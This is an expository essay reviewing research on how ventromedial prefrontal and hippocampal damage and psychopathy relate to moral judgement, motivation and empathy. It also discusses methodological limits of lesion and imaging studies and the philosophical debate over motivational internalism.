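Saver and Damasio examined how a patient reasoned about moral problems, but not whether patients reach the same verdicts as other people. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) with six patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, acquired as adults. All six had weak skin responses to emotional pictures. A clinician who did not know the hypothesis rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage that spared the areas thought important for emotion.

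Everyone read 50 scenarios adapted from those of Greene's team and answered "yes" or "no" to a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen had no moral content, 11 were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert the runaway train, and 21 were personal ones, such as whether to push the man off the footbridge. Ten other volunteers rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal acts averaged 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

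The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral scenarios or the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal dilemmas, the odds that a vmPFC patient would approve of the act were 2.8 times those for a healthy person and 3.3 times those for a patient with other damage.

Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal dilemmas by how much the comparison groups agreed. In eight low-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, virtually everyone in those groups rejected the act, and the vmPFC patients rejected it every time. The other 13 were high-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. In these, the vmPFC patients' odds of approving the act were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients, and they approved more often in all 13.

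The proposed acts were about equally upsetting in both sets, so a loss of emotion alone does not explain why the patients answered normally in one set and abnormally in the other. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit rules. A rule against harming people is enough to settle the low-conflict cases. In the high-conflict cases, it conflicts with a rule to save as many people as possible, and an ordinary person's horror at the act helps them choose between the two. A patient who feels little horror is more likely to endorse harming someone to save more people.

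This explanation is plausible, but many of the low-conflict acts benefit only the person who performs them, while most of the high-conflict acts save lives. The results may therefore show only that the patients still required a good reason for doing harm. The patients may simply have been less averse to harming the victim. The results don't show that they cared more than usual about the people they would save. Such concern would be surprising in people with so little empathy.

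According to Schneider and Koenigs, other studies have found the same tendency to approve, and one found that patients' skin responses were weak while they approved of such harms. Patients also judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did. Judging a failed poisoner harshly requires giving weight to his intention, so the damage seems to affect both patients' own feelings about harm and how they use other people's motives in their judgements.

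### How the patients treat other people

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any offer, but Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, report that most people refuse less than about a third of the total. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, found that vmPFC patients were even more likely than other people to reject the most unfair offers, in which they would get one, two or three dollars out of ten. If these patients simply had less emotion, we would expect them to be unusually calm about unfair treatment and to reject fewer of these offers.

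The patients therefore seemed to react with too little emotion to killing and too much to unfair offers of money. Koenigs and colleagues explain this by proposing that the damage reduces social emotions such as compassion and guilt but also leaves patients less able to control anger when provoked. The dilemmas describe harm to imaginary people, while an insulting offer affects the patient directly. This explanation fits the patients' everyday irritability, but anger may not be the whole cause. In a later experiment, patients were less inclined to reject unfair offers when the money was more immediate and conspicuous. They may therefore have been undervaluing an abstract, delayed reward rather than losing their tempers.

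Other games measure generosity more directly. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other has no say. Frith and Singer say that players usually give about a fifth of the total. Schneider and Koenigs report that vmPFC patients gave less than other people, and repaid less to partners who had trusted them with money. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex* reports on six patients whose choices fitted a model in which they felt less guilt about getting more than their partners.

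A patient who gives away little money may care less about other people or may value money differently. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring people's willingness to exert physical effort instead. Participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handle with 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum strength to earn between two and ten. The credits went to the participant on half of the trials, and on the other half to another person whom the participant had met without learning who they were. The study included 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people.

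The vmPFC patients earned about as much for themselves as healthy people and patients with other damage did. But they earned 27 per cent less for another person than the healthy people did, and 24 per cent less than the patients with other damage. They chose to work for the other person less often, and squeezed less hard when they did. This is the best evidence so far that vmPFC damage can weaken the motive to help, because general apathy or indifference to money should also have reduced what the patients earned for themselves.

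The lowered motivation may not extend to every form of concern. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, had 13 vmPFC patients choose, 40 times, between attending to the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. The patients chose the feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people, although the researchers had expected the patients to avoid them. A second version of the task, about imagining another person's reactions to pictures, also showed no difference. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and choosing to think about someone's feelings commits a person to very little. Even so, the result makes it harder to say that these patients have stopped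 caring altogether.

### Damage that shifts judgement the other way

Damage to the hippocampus, a temporal-lobe structure important for memory and closely connected to the vmPFC, has the opposite effect on moral judgement. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave the 2007 scenarios to five men with damage to both hippocampi and 11 healthy men. The patients approved of only 33.8 per cent of the high-conflict harms, while the healthy men approved of 65.0 per cent. The vmPFC patients in the 2007 study had approved of 70.5 per cent.

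So the healthy men in the later study approved almost as often as the vmPFC patients in the earlier one. Together, the odds ratio of 4.7 and the figure of 70.5 per cent imply that the healthy people in 2007 approved roughly a third of the time, about as often as the hippocampal patients did. Sex may explain part of the gap between the two healthy groups. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues cite a study of 100 adults in which men gave more utilitarian answers than women, and half of the vmPFC patients were women, as were half of the people in their sex-matched comparison groups. Each study still shows a difference between patients and their own comparison group, but it would be a mistake to treat any single approval rate as normal and diagnose people by how far they depart from it.

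The two groups also differed in how they reached their answers. Most of the healthy men said they had pictured the high-conflict scenes vividly and weighed their horror at the act against the lives it would save. The hippocampal patients mostly did not picture the scenes, and said they had relied on gut feeling. They also had stronger skin responses than the healthy men, even to scenarios about harvesting turnips. McCormick and colleagues infer that the patients could not imagine the benefits of the act clearly enough to offset their immediate aversion.

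### Four explanations of the damage

According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the vmPFC links what a person knows about an option to a bodily emotional response, which then steers the decision. The best-known evidence for it is a card game in which two decks give large rewards but lose money in the long run, while two others make a profit. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid the bad decks and begin to sweat slightly before choosing from them. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing the bad decks and do not show this response. The hypothesis explains why EVR could list options but not choose between them, and it fits the patients' approval of high-conflict harms. It explains their anger less well, and Schneider and Koenigs cite studies in which patients reported normal moods and regret.

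Another explanation is that the patients weigh values badly. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describe the view that the vmPFC represents the value of options on a common scale. If so, damage to it should disturb every kind of choice, including those with no moral content. Patients do choose less consistently between foods, colours and famous people. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found that their preferences vary more but are still transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C.

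Unreliable weighing would explain EVR's finances, but not the patients' judgements in the dilemmas. It should push approval towards 50 per cent in every dilemma, yet the patients never approved of the low-conflict acts. It also does not explain why Lockwood's patients worked normally for themselves. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, add that if the vmPFC only combined emotional signals from elsewhere with other considerations, damage should leave the aversion to killing unchecked, and patients would refuse more often.

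Hu and Jiang prefer to explain the results by emotion regulation. On their view, the vmPFC produces a feeling of aversion by comparing an act with a moral principle, then adjusts the feeling according to the person's goals. A patient with vmPFC damage therefore feels too little aversion to pushing the man and cannot calm his anger at an unfair offer. This explains both results, but only by giving the region two functions with opposite effects. If damage can produce either too little emotion or too much, Hu and Jiang have to specify in advance which to expect in a new task. They begin to do this by distinguishing emotions that depend on a moral principle from simpler reactions such as anger.

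The remaining explanation is that patients with vmPFC damage have trouble imagining future and fictitious scenes, and someone who cannot picture a death may approve of it more easily. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the vmPFC initiates mental imagery and the hippocampus constructs the scenes. But hippocampal patients also imagine scenes poorly, and they approve less often. Poor imagination must therefore combine with something else, probably weak aversion, to produce the vmPFC patients' answers.

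Weak aversion to harm best explains the dilemmas, while faulty valuation better explains the card game and EVR's business decisions. Both explanations may be correct, since "vmPFC" refers to a large area without clear borders. When Lockwood and colleagues mapped their patients' lesions in detail, damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help than damage elsewhere, and damage further to the side was associated with more.

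### What a lesion can show

A lesion can show that a region matters for an ability without showing what the region contributes. Eye damage would also change how people answer written dilemmas, though the eyes don't produce moral judgements. Researchers therefore give patients tasks that differ in a single respect. The strongest evidence comes from a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs function A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. In one study, for example, vmPFC patients reported taking other people's perspectives less than usual but catching their emotions normally, while patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus reported the reverse. Given this pattern, neither ability can simply be a harder version of the other. The dilemma studies do not form a double dissociation, because vmPFC and hippocampal damage alter the same judgement in opposite directions.

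It is hard to infer even that a region matters. Samples are small, usually fewer than ten patients, so one or two unusual people can change the result. Approval of high-conflict harms varied widely among the six patients in the 2007 study, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Researchers seldom have test results from before the injury. The cause of the damage also matters. A slow-growing tumour gives the rest of the brain time to reorganise, which can hide what the lost tissue used to do, and a burst aneurysm or a blow to the head can cause damage well beyond the visible lesion. Two of the six patients had had tumours and the other four burst aneurysms.

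Damage can also impair distant regions by cutting the fibres that connect them. In a 2018 review, McCormick and colleagues note that lesions of the vmPFC or hippocampus often damage the pathways between them, which makes it hard to isolate what either region does by itself. A patient may behave differently because the vmPFC is missing, because the hippocampus no longer receives its signals, or for both reasons.

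The case reports confirm that no single region is responsible for decent conduct. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched for previously normal people who developed lasting antisocial behaviour after an injury to the frontal lobes or neighbouring areas, and found only 85 in the literature up to April 2018. In 37 of them, the damage was on one side only. Other authors have reported similar changes after damage outside the vmPFC, including to the temporal lobes, thalamus and brainstem, while some people with extensive damage to both frontal lobes showed no such change. The published cases may also exaggerate the link between brain damage and antisocial behaviour, since doctors have more reason to write up a patient who starts stealing than one whose conduct doesn't change.

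Researchers use lesion network mapping to try to explain how damage in different places can have the same effect. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* argues that if a function depends on a circuit, damage to any of several parts of the circuit should disrupt it. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, a 2026 study of 61 lesions, researchers outlined each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions where activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. Finally, they overlaid the resulting maps to find the regions that most of them shared.

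In 2018, Darby and colleagues applied the method to 17 cases in which criminal behaviour began after a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in every case, but every lesion site was connected to the same network, which included regions that other studies had linked to moral judgement, valuation and understanding other minds. The team found a similar pattern in 23 further cases in which it was less certain that the behaviour began after the lesion.

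*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) casts doubt on such results. It re-examined several studies and found that the method produces very similar networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy, and that even random lesions lead to much the same map. This happens because every study samples the same table of connections between healthy brain regions, much as almost any random selection of airports will have flights to the same few hubs. Darby's team found that their network differed from those for four other conditions, which is some protection against this problem. But until someone shows that the network also differs from what random lesions would produce, it is weak evidence about the causes of crime. Even if the network is sound, calling part of it a "morality" region would be a reverse inference.

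### Do the patients refute internalism?

Philosophers have used these patients to test motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motive not to do it. Internalists say that a person who calls lying wrong but has no inclination at all to avoid it doesn't really think it wrong. Externalists say that such a person can really think it wrong, because they believe the motive comes from something besides the judgement, such as a desire to do what is right.

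In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that people with vmPFC damage are actual cases of this kind. They make normal moral judgements, as EVR's test results show, and they speak the same language as everyone else. Yet their conduct and their missing skin responses suggest that these judgements do not motivate them. If so, moral judgement does not necessarily bring a motive. The argument requires the motive to be entirely absent, because internalists accept that a motive can lose to a stronger one. For example, a man who commits adultery while thinking it wrong may still have been reluctant. Roskies therefore relies on the missing skin responses as well as the bad behaviour.

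Some internalists make the weaker claim that a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. They could then say that vmPFC patients are irrational. Roskies replies that this view is uninteresting unless its defenders can explain practical rationality without simply defining it as being motivated by one's moral judgements. That is a fair demand, but internalists can use EVR's case to meet it. He also failed to act on his judgements about money and work, which is independent evidence that his practical reasoning was defective.

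Michael Cholbi objected in 2006 that Roskies had not shown that the patients have the moral beliefs they express. We normally judge what people believe by their actions as well as their words. If a patient says that lying is wrong but nothing he does or feels reflects it, he may be repeating what other people call wrong. Roskies answered that the patients understood moral terms before their injuries and that the damage leaves their language and general knowledge intact, so it would be strange if it destroyed only their moral beliefs.

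Roskies has the stronger argument. If defenders of internalism always took a lack of motivation as evidence that a belief was missing, no patient could ever be a counterexample to their view. But Cholbi is right that Roskies's test, like Batson's experiments, depends on a prior assumption about what people believe.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) raised a more damaging objection. They distinguish judging in the abstract that lying is wrong from judging, in the middle of a conversation, "I ought not to say this." Internalism is most plausible for the second kind of judgement, but researchers mostly test the first, by asking patients about hypothetical cases. EVR could list the options in a story and still not know what he would do. If patients fail to judge what they should do at the time, their bad behaviour does not show that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated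 by it.

In 2006, Beer and colleagues found that patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC, talked to a stranger about inappropriately personal matters without realising they were behaving badly. When they later watched themselves on video, they were embarrassed. They had apparently failed to judge their own conduct at the time, and reacted much as other people would once they did.

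The claim that the patients have no moral motive is also doubtful. Skin conductance measures arousal, and people do many things they think right, such as returning a library book, without much arousal. A weak response to a picture of mutilation is poor evidence that someone has no inclination to keep a promise. The patients in Lockwood's experiment also did a good deal of work for a stranger. They accepted about 81 per cent of the easiest offers, averaged over those that benefited themselves and those that benefited the stranger. Even if they accepted every offer of the first kind, they must have accepted at least 62 per cent of the second. They may have worked out of kindness rather than because they judged it right, and their damage may have been milder than EVR's. But Roskies's argument requires patients with no moral motivation, and the largest study shows only that motivation was reduced.

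The patients therefore make the strongest form of internalism harder to believe, though they do not refute internalism altogether. People can evidently retain much of their moral knowledge while it influences their actions much less. People with psychopathy provide a second test of internalism, and the same doubt arises about whether their moral judgements are genuine.

### What the evidence can decide about moral motivation

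Schroeder, Roskies and Nichols (2010) compare four theories of how people come to act morally in *Moral Motivation*. Instrumentalists hold that a person starts with a desire to do what is right, or some other suitable desire, and acts when she forms a belief about how to satisfy it. Cognitivists hold that a belief about what is right can motivate her without a prior desire. Sentimentalists hold that moral motivation begins with emotions such as compassion or guilt. Personalists, who follow Aristotle, hold that it comes from good character, which combines moral knowledge, trained habits and emotional dispositions.

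Schroeder and his co-authors tentatively conclude that the neuroscience fits cognitivism least well. If vmPFC patients have normal moral beliefs but lack the motives that usually accompany them, the beliefs alone are not enough to motivate them. They also point to Parkinson's disease, in which the loss of cells that supply the brain's reward system with dopamine makes it hard to start any voluntary movement. Because they identify desires with states of the reward system, they take this as evidence that beliefs do not produce action without desire.

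A cognitivist can reasonably reply that a belief may cause a motive without the help of a desire and still need an intact brain to do so, just as a match can light a fire only if there is oxygen. The vmPFC might be part of the route by which moral beliefs influence action. Lesions therefore count against the claim that moral belief is always sufficient for motivation, but not against the claim that it sometimes produces motivation without a prior desire. To test the second claim, researchers would have to identify the desire separately and check whether the belief has any effect without it. The argument from Parkinson's disease takes this approach, but it depends on identifying desire with the reward system, which cognitivists need not accept.

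Sentimentalists can cite the patients' weak guilt and empathy, and their readiness to approve of sacrificing someone, as evidence that moral judgement depends on emotion. But the same patients rejected every low-conflict harm, so strong social emotions do not seem to be necessary for every moral judgement. Sentimentalists could reply that the patients were applying rules they had learned when their emotions were normal. People with childhood damage reason poorly about morality, which gives that reply some support. The reply still implies, though, that a person can go on making a moral judgement after losing most of the emotion behind it.

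Personalists expect moral conduct to depend on several abilities working together, so their theory allows for patients who keep some of these abilities and lose others. It allows for almost any mixture, so finding one gives it little support. EVR's case does count against a version in which long practice makes good conduct automatic, since 35 years of responsible living did not preserve his good conduct after the damage.

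Instrumentalists could say that the damage weakens the desire to do what is right, or that it leaves the desire intact but prevents the patient from connecting it with the situation in front of him. We could tell these explanations apart, because a patient with an intact desire should behave better when someone points out what the situation requires. Beer's patients were embarrassed when they watched videos of themselves, which suggests that some of them still had the desire.

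Identifying which desire changed is harder. Lockwood's patients worked less for the stranger, but healthy people might work for her because they want her to have the money, want to be fair, or want the experimenters to think well of them. A lesion that weakened any of these desires could reduce the number of credits she received. The experiment shows that vmPFC damage can make people less willing to help, but it does not show whether the damage weakened their concern for the other person.

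## Do people with psychopathy know what is wrong without caring?

People with psychopathy often harm others without apparent remorse. Writers have long disagreed about whether they fail to understand that the harm is wrong, or understand it and don't care. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, trace the idea that people with psychopathy lack a moral sense back to the British physician James Prichard, who wrote of "moral insanity" in the 1830s. The answer matters in court, because some scholars argue that people who cannot reason about morality should be able to plead insanity. It also matters to philosophers, because someone who sincerely judged cruelty wrong but had no motive at all to avoid it would refute motivational internalism.

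### How the checklist scores a person

Researchers who study offenders usually identify psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads his criminal and institutional records, and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. Hare diagnoses psychopathy at 30 or more, according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, though some European researchers use a lower threshold.

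Eighteen of the items fall into four facets. The interpersonal facet includes glib charm and habitual lying, and the affective facet includes lack of remorse and callousness. The lifestyle facet includes impulsiveness and irresponsibility. The antisocial facet covers poor control of temper, childhood behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and variety of offences. The other two items concern promiscuity and short-lived marriages.

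Two men with the same total score can differ a good deal in how callous they are. A man could score zero on all four affective items and still reach 32 with full marks on the other sixteen, though this is unlikely because the traits tend to occur together. Scores also depend on the assessor. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues led more than 100 forensic experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts then scored the same case files, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

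Some explanations that appeal to psychopathy are circular because several of the items used to diagnose it record past offences. Suppose a court asks why a man has committed burglaries, assaults and frauds, and an expert answers that he has psychopathy. Those crimes are part of the evidence for the diagnosis, so the expert has partly restated the facts that the court wanted explained.

Prediction does not have this problem, since past offences can help predict future ones without explaining them. But in 2010 Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid compared nine tools for predicting violence and found that the interpersonal and affective items of the PCL-R, on their own, predicted men's violence no better than chance. These are the items most relevant to a man's motives, so the whole checklist's ability to predict violence is poor evidence that callousness causes it.

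Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argued in the same year that criminal behaviour is a possible consequence of psychopathy rather than a central part of it. Hare and Craig Neumann replied that the checklist measures a broad antisocial tendency, which need not lead to a conviction and is as much a part of the disorder as callousness. They may be right about what the disorder includes, but explaining a man's crimes by his character is still circular unless there is evidence of his character besides the crimes.

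### Moral rules and conventions

The best-known evidence that people with psychopathy lack moral knowledge comes from a 1995 study by James Blair. He used a task from developmental psychology that tests whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Hitting another child breaks a moral rule, while talking in class breaks a conventional one. Most young children say that talking would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The reason they give is that hitting hurts someone.

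Blair expected people with psychopathy to treat moral rules as mere conventions. On his theory, signs of distress normally make people stop what they are doing, and children learn that certain acts are wrong by associating them with a victim's distress. A child who was unmoved by distress would not learn this. Blair compared ten men who had high PCL-R scores with ten who had low scores. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the high scorers were psychiatric patients in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder.

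The high scorers failed to separate the two kinds of rule, but in a different way than Blair had predicted: they said that acts like talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. They also referred less often to the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that these patients wanted to appear reformed and called every breach serious because they couldn't tell which rules were moral. But a patient who hopes for release has reason to condemn every breach even if he can tell which rules are moral.

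In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues changed the task so that this strategy would not work. They asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort a list of acts and told them that exactly half were moral wrongs. An offender who labelled talking in class a moral wrong would have one fewer label for acts like hitting. Total PCL-R scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Aharoni's team concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

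That conclusion is rightly modest, because the new task also had problems. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that telling people how many acts belong in each category makes the sorting easier, and reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the offenders' answers. An intelligent person can learn which acts other people call moral wrongs from how they talk. Offenders who scored higher on the affective facet also sorted the acts less accurately, as Blair's theory would predict. Aharoni's team overturned the claim that psychopathic offenders in general fail the task, but lack of feeling may still make it harder.

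Someone can also know what other people consider wrong and disagree with them. In an experiment described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some American online workers said whether they personally found an act in a dilemma acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed from others only in how they understood society's standards, psychopathy should be equally related to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differ in both their understanding of society's standards and their own standards.

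### Verdicts on dilemmas

The slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care comes from a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues. They gave psychopathic offenders and comparison groups sacrificial dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, and found similar patterns of judgement. They concluded that the psychopathic offenders had normal moral knowledge but too little motivation to act on it.

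The experiment gives only weak support to the claim about knowledge. Marshall and colleagues list 32 participants for it and a correlation of 0.02 between psychopathy and approval of the sacrifice. With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The experiment gives no direct support to the claim about caring, because the offenders' indifference was part of their diagnosis and the dilemmas did not measure it.

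Michael Koenigs and others got a different result in 2012, when they tested 48 prisoners. Psychopathic prisoners approved of impersonal harms, such as diverting the runaway train, more often than other prisoners did. For personal harms, such as pushing the man, the difference was clearest among psychopathic prisoners with little anxiety. Patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, judge impersonal dilemmas normally and personal ones abnormally. This is a reason to doubt that "acquired sociopathy" is simply psychopathy that starts later in life.

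Marshall and colleagues pooled 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. Some participants judged sacrificial dilemmas, and others took tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In a typical Kohlberg problem, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The tests measure which reasons a person finds important, such as avoiding punishment or protecting human rights, not whether the person would steal the drug.

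The pooled correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22. Psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and a statistically non-significant 0.10 for the Kohlberg tests. A study with 32 participants would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so Cima's null result is compatible with the pooled one.

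Even 0.14 may be too high, because published samples averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67, and chance can explain only a small part of that spread. Marshall and colleagues also had to count approval of sacrificing one person to save several as a sign of unusual moral judgement. But a person may approve because he values the lives saved or because he doesn't mind killing the one, as Quinlan and Cohen's criticism of such labels suggests.

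The meta-analysis makes it hard to believe that people with psychopathy have a large, general deficit in moral judgement. It does not settle the dispute between Blair and Aharoni, because it did not include the moral/conventional task. Defenders of a deficit can also argue that total psychopathy scores hide the effects of particular traits, or that judgements about hypothetical problems are a poor guide to judgements about real ones. *Rational, emotional, or both?* gives some support to the first point. Offenders' total PCL-R scores had no meaningful link to their moral decisions, but different components predicted opposite decisions.

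Better evidence for a gap between judgement and motive comes from asking the same people whether an act is acceptable and whether they would do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students both questions about a series of dilemmas. Students with stronger psychopathic traits more often said they would sacrifice one person to save others, but they were not significantly more likely to call it acceptable. We would expect this pattern if psychopathic traits affected motives more than moral beliefs. However, a significant result for one question and not the other does not by itself show that the traits are related more strongly to choice than to judgement. The students were also predicting their own behaviour in situations they would almost certainly never face.

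### Empathy on request

If people with psychopathy usually know that hurting someone is wrong, they may be indifferent because they do not share the victim's feelings. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues compared vicarious brain activity in 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control participants. Vicarious activity occurs in regions that respond both when a person experiences something and when they see it happen to someone else.

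The experiment had three parts, all conducted in an fMRI scanner (University of Groningen, 2013). Participants first watched films of one person touching another's hand in an affectionate, painful, dismissive or neutral way. They then watched the films again while trying to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to identify the brain regions involved in having the experience. The team could then look for vicarious activity in regions that had responded in these participants, instead of relying on findings from other studies.

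When the participants simply watched the films, these regions were less active in the offenders than in the control group. The difference was much smaller when the participants tried to empathize with the people in the films. The offenders could evidently produce this kind of activity when they tried.

Keysers and Gazzola explain the result by distinguishing the ability to empathise from the propensity to empathise. Ability is what a person can do when he tries, and propensity is how readily he does it without being asked. A swindler might use the ability to work out what would reassure a lonely widow, then feel nothing when she loses her savings. Keysers and Gazzola suggest that propensity may predict costly helping better than ability does. Meffert's experiment could not test this because it gave participants nobody to help.

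Tests of perspective-taking support the distinction. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task requires them to take another person's perspective, but considerably worse when it does not. These tests complement the scans because they measure performance. But they mostly test whether someone knows what another person thinks, and a person can know this without sharing any feeling.

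Another possible explanation is that the instruction reduced the difference by changing what the offenders paid attention to. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, note that psychopathy involves abnormal attention, which in turn affects emotional processing. If the offenders had been paying little attention to the hands, any instruction to study the hands closely might have increased the activity, even one that did not mention feelings. Asking participants to judge how fast the hands moved would be a suitable comparison.

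The order of the viewings could also have affected the result. Participants had to watch freely before they heard the instruction, because they could not have forgotten it afterwards. If the control group responded less to films they had already seen, the gap between the groups could have narrowed even if the offenders' responses changed little.

The offenders may also have followed the instruction by imagining the touch on their own hands. Another team's results make this more plausible. The team scanned 121 imprisoned men while they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined either themselves or someone else being hurt. In regions associated with empathy for pain, the most psychopathic men showed a typical response when they imagined being hurt themselves, but an atypical one when they imagined another person being hurt. So an instruction may make an offender imagine pain without making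 him respond normally to someone else's pain.

The scans also did not establish what the offenders felt. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation of Meffert's findings "somewhat speculative" because the findings are purely neural. The claim that the offenders empathised when asked is a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental state, and the same regions may become active when someone only imagines a movement or a touch.

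*Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014) discusses evidence that autistic people can show the same pattern as people with psychopathy, with fairly normal vicarious activity when the instructions encourage it and abnormal activity when they do not. Autism is not a disorder of callousness, so if both groups show this pattern, reduced spontaneous activity cannot by itself show that someone doesn't care about others.

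### How consistent is the imaging evidence?

Meffert's study was small, and imaging research has not yet produced a clear account of psychopathy that it could fit. Blair attributed psychopathy mainly to a poorly functioning amygdala, while other researchers have attributed it to the frontal lobes or a wider set of regions involved in emotion. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 fMRI studies to find which results recur across the whole brain. They also identified 68 imaging studies that had analysed regions chosen in advance to test a theory. A study that examines only the amygdala may find a difference there but cannot show whether other regions differ more.

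Psychopathy was associated with more activity during tasks in several regions near the midline of the brain, many of them in the default mode network, and in the medial temporal lobe, including the amygdala. It was associated with less activity in part of the dorsal anterior cingulate. The amygdala result is evidence against the idea that the amygdala responds too weakly to everything in psychopathic people. It does not refute Blair's theory, which concerns responses to distress in particular, because the studies used many different tasks. Inferring from the cingulate result that psychopathic people share less of other people's pain would be another weak reverse inference, for the reasons Yarkoni gave.

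Studies of brain structure avoid the problem of comparing different tasks, but researchers have often summarised them misleadingly. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared 38 original studies with 45 reviews of such research. The original studies reported 791 comparisons or correlations, of which 64.1 per cent were null (not statistically significant). The reviews reported 1,001 effects, of which only 9 per cent were null. Someone who read only the reviews would therefore think that the brains of people with psychopathy differ from other brains far more consistently than the original studies found.

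Jalava and colleagues found that reviews recommending uses in the criminal justice system were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones. This is worrying because lawyers have already presented brain scans of psychopathic defendants in court, including in death penalty hearings.

A null result in a small study does not rule out a difference, and 36 per cent of the original effects were positive. If there were no real differences and no selective reporting, we would expect only about 5 per cent to be positive at the usual threshold. But researchers can choose among many analyses and journals prefer positive findings, so some of the excess is probably spurious. The count also does not show whether the positive findings agree on which regions differ or in what direction.

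Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a co-author of the 2021 review, extends the criticism to the whole construct in his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025). He argues that research has failed to support the usual picture of psychopathy and that the diagnosis does harm in the justice system. Defenders of the PCL-R can answer that a personality measure can be useful without a matching brain abnormality. Psychologists measure conscientiousness without one, and people with high PCL-R scores do commit more crimes on average. This is a fair defence of using the PCL-R to describe people and predict their behaviour. Using it to explain their behaviour requires independent evidence that the affective traits influence conduct, and Yang's results give little reason to assume that they influence violence.

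### From a group difference to one man's motive

Even a real and well-replicated difference between groups would reveal little about an individual. Suppose a brain measure is on average half a standard deviation lower in prisoners with psychopathy than in other prisoners, and 200 of the 1,000 men in a prison have psychopathy. An expert draws a line halfway between the two averages and treats any score below it as a sign of psychopathy. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 120 of the 200 men with psychopathy will fall below the line, but so will about 321 of the other 800. A score below the line therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1.5 and raises the probability that a particular man has psychopathy from 20 to only 27 per cent.

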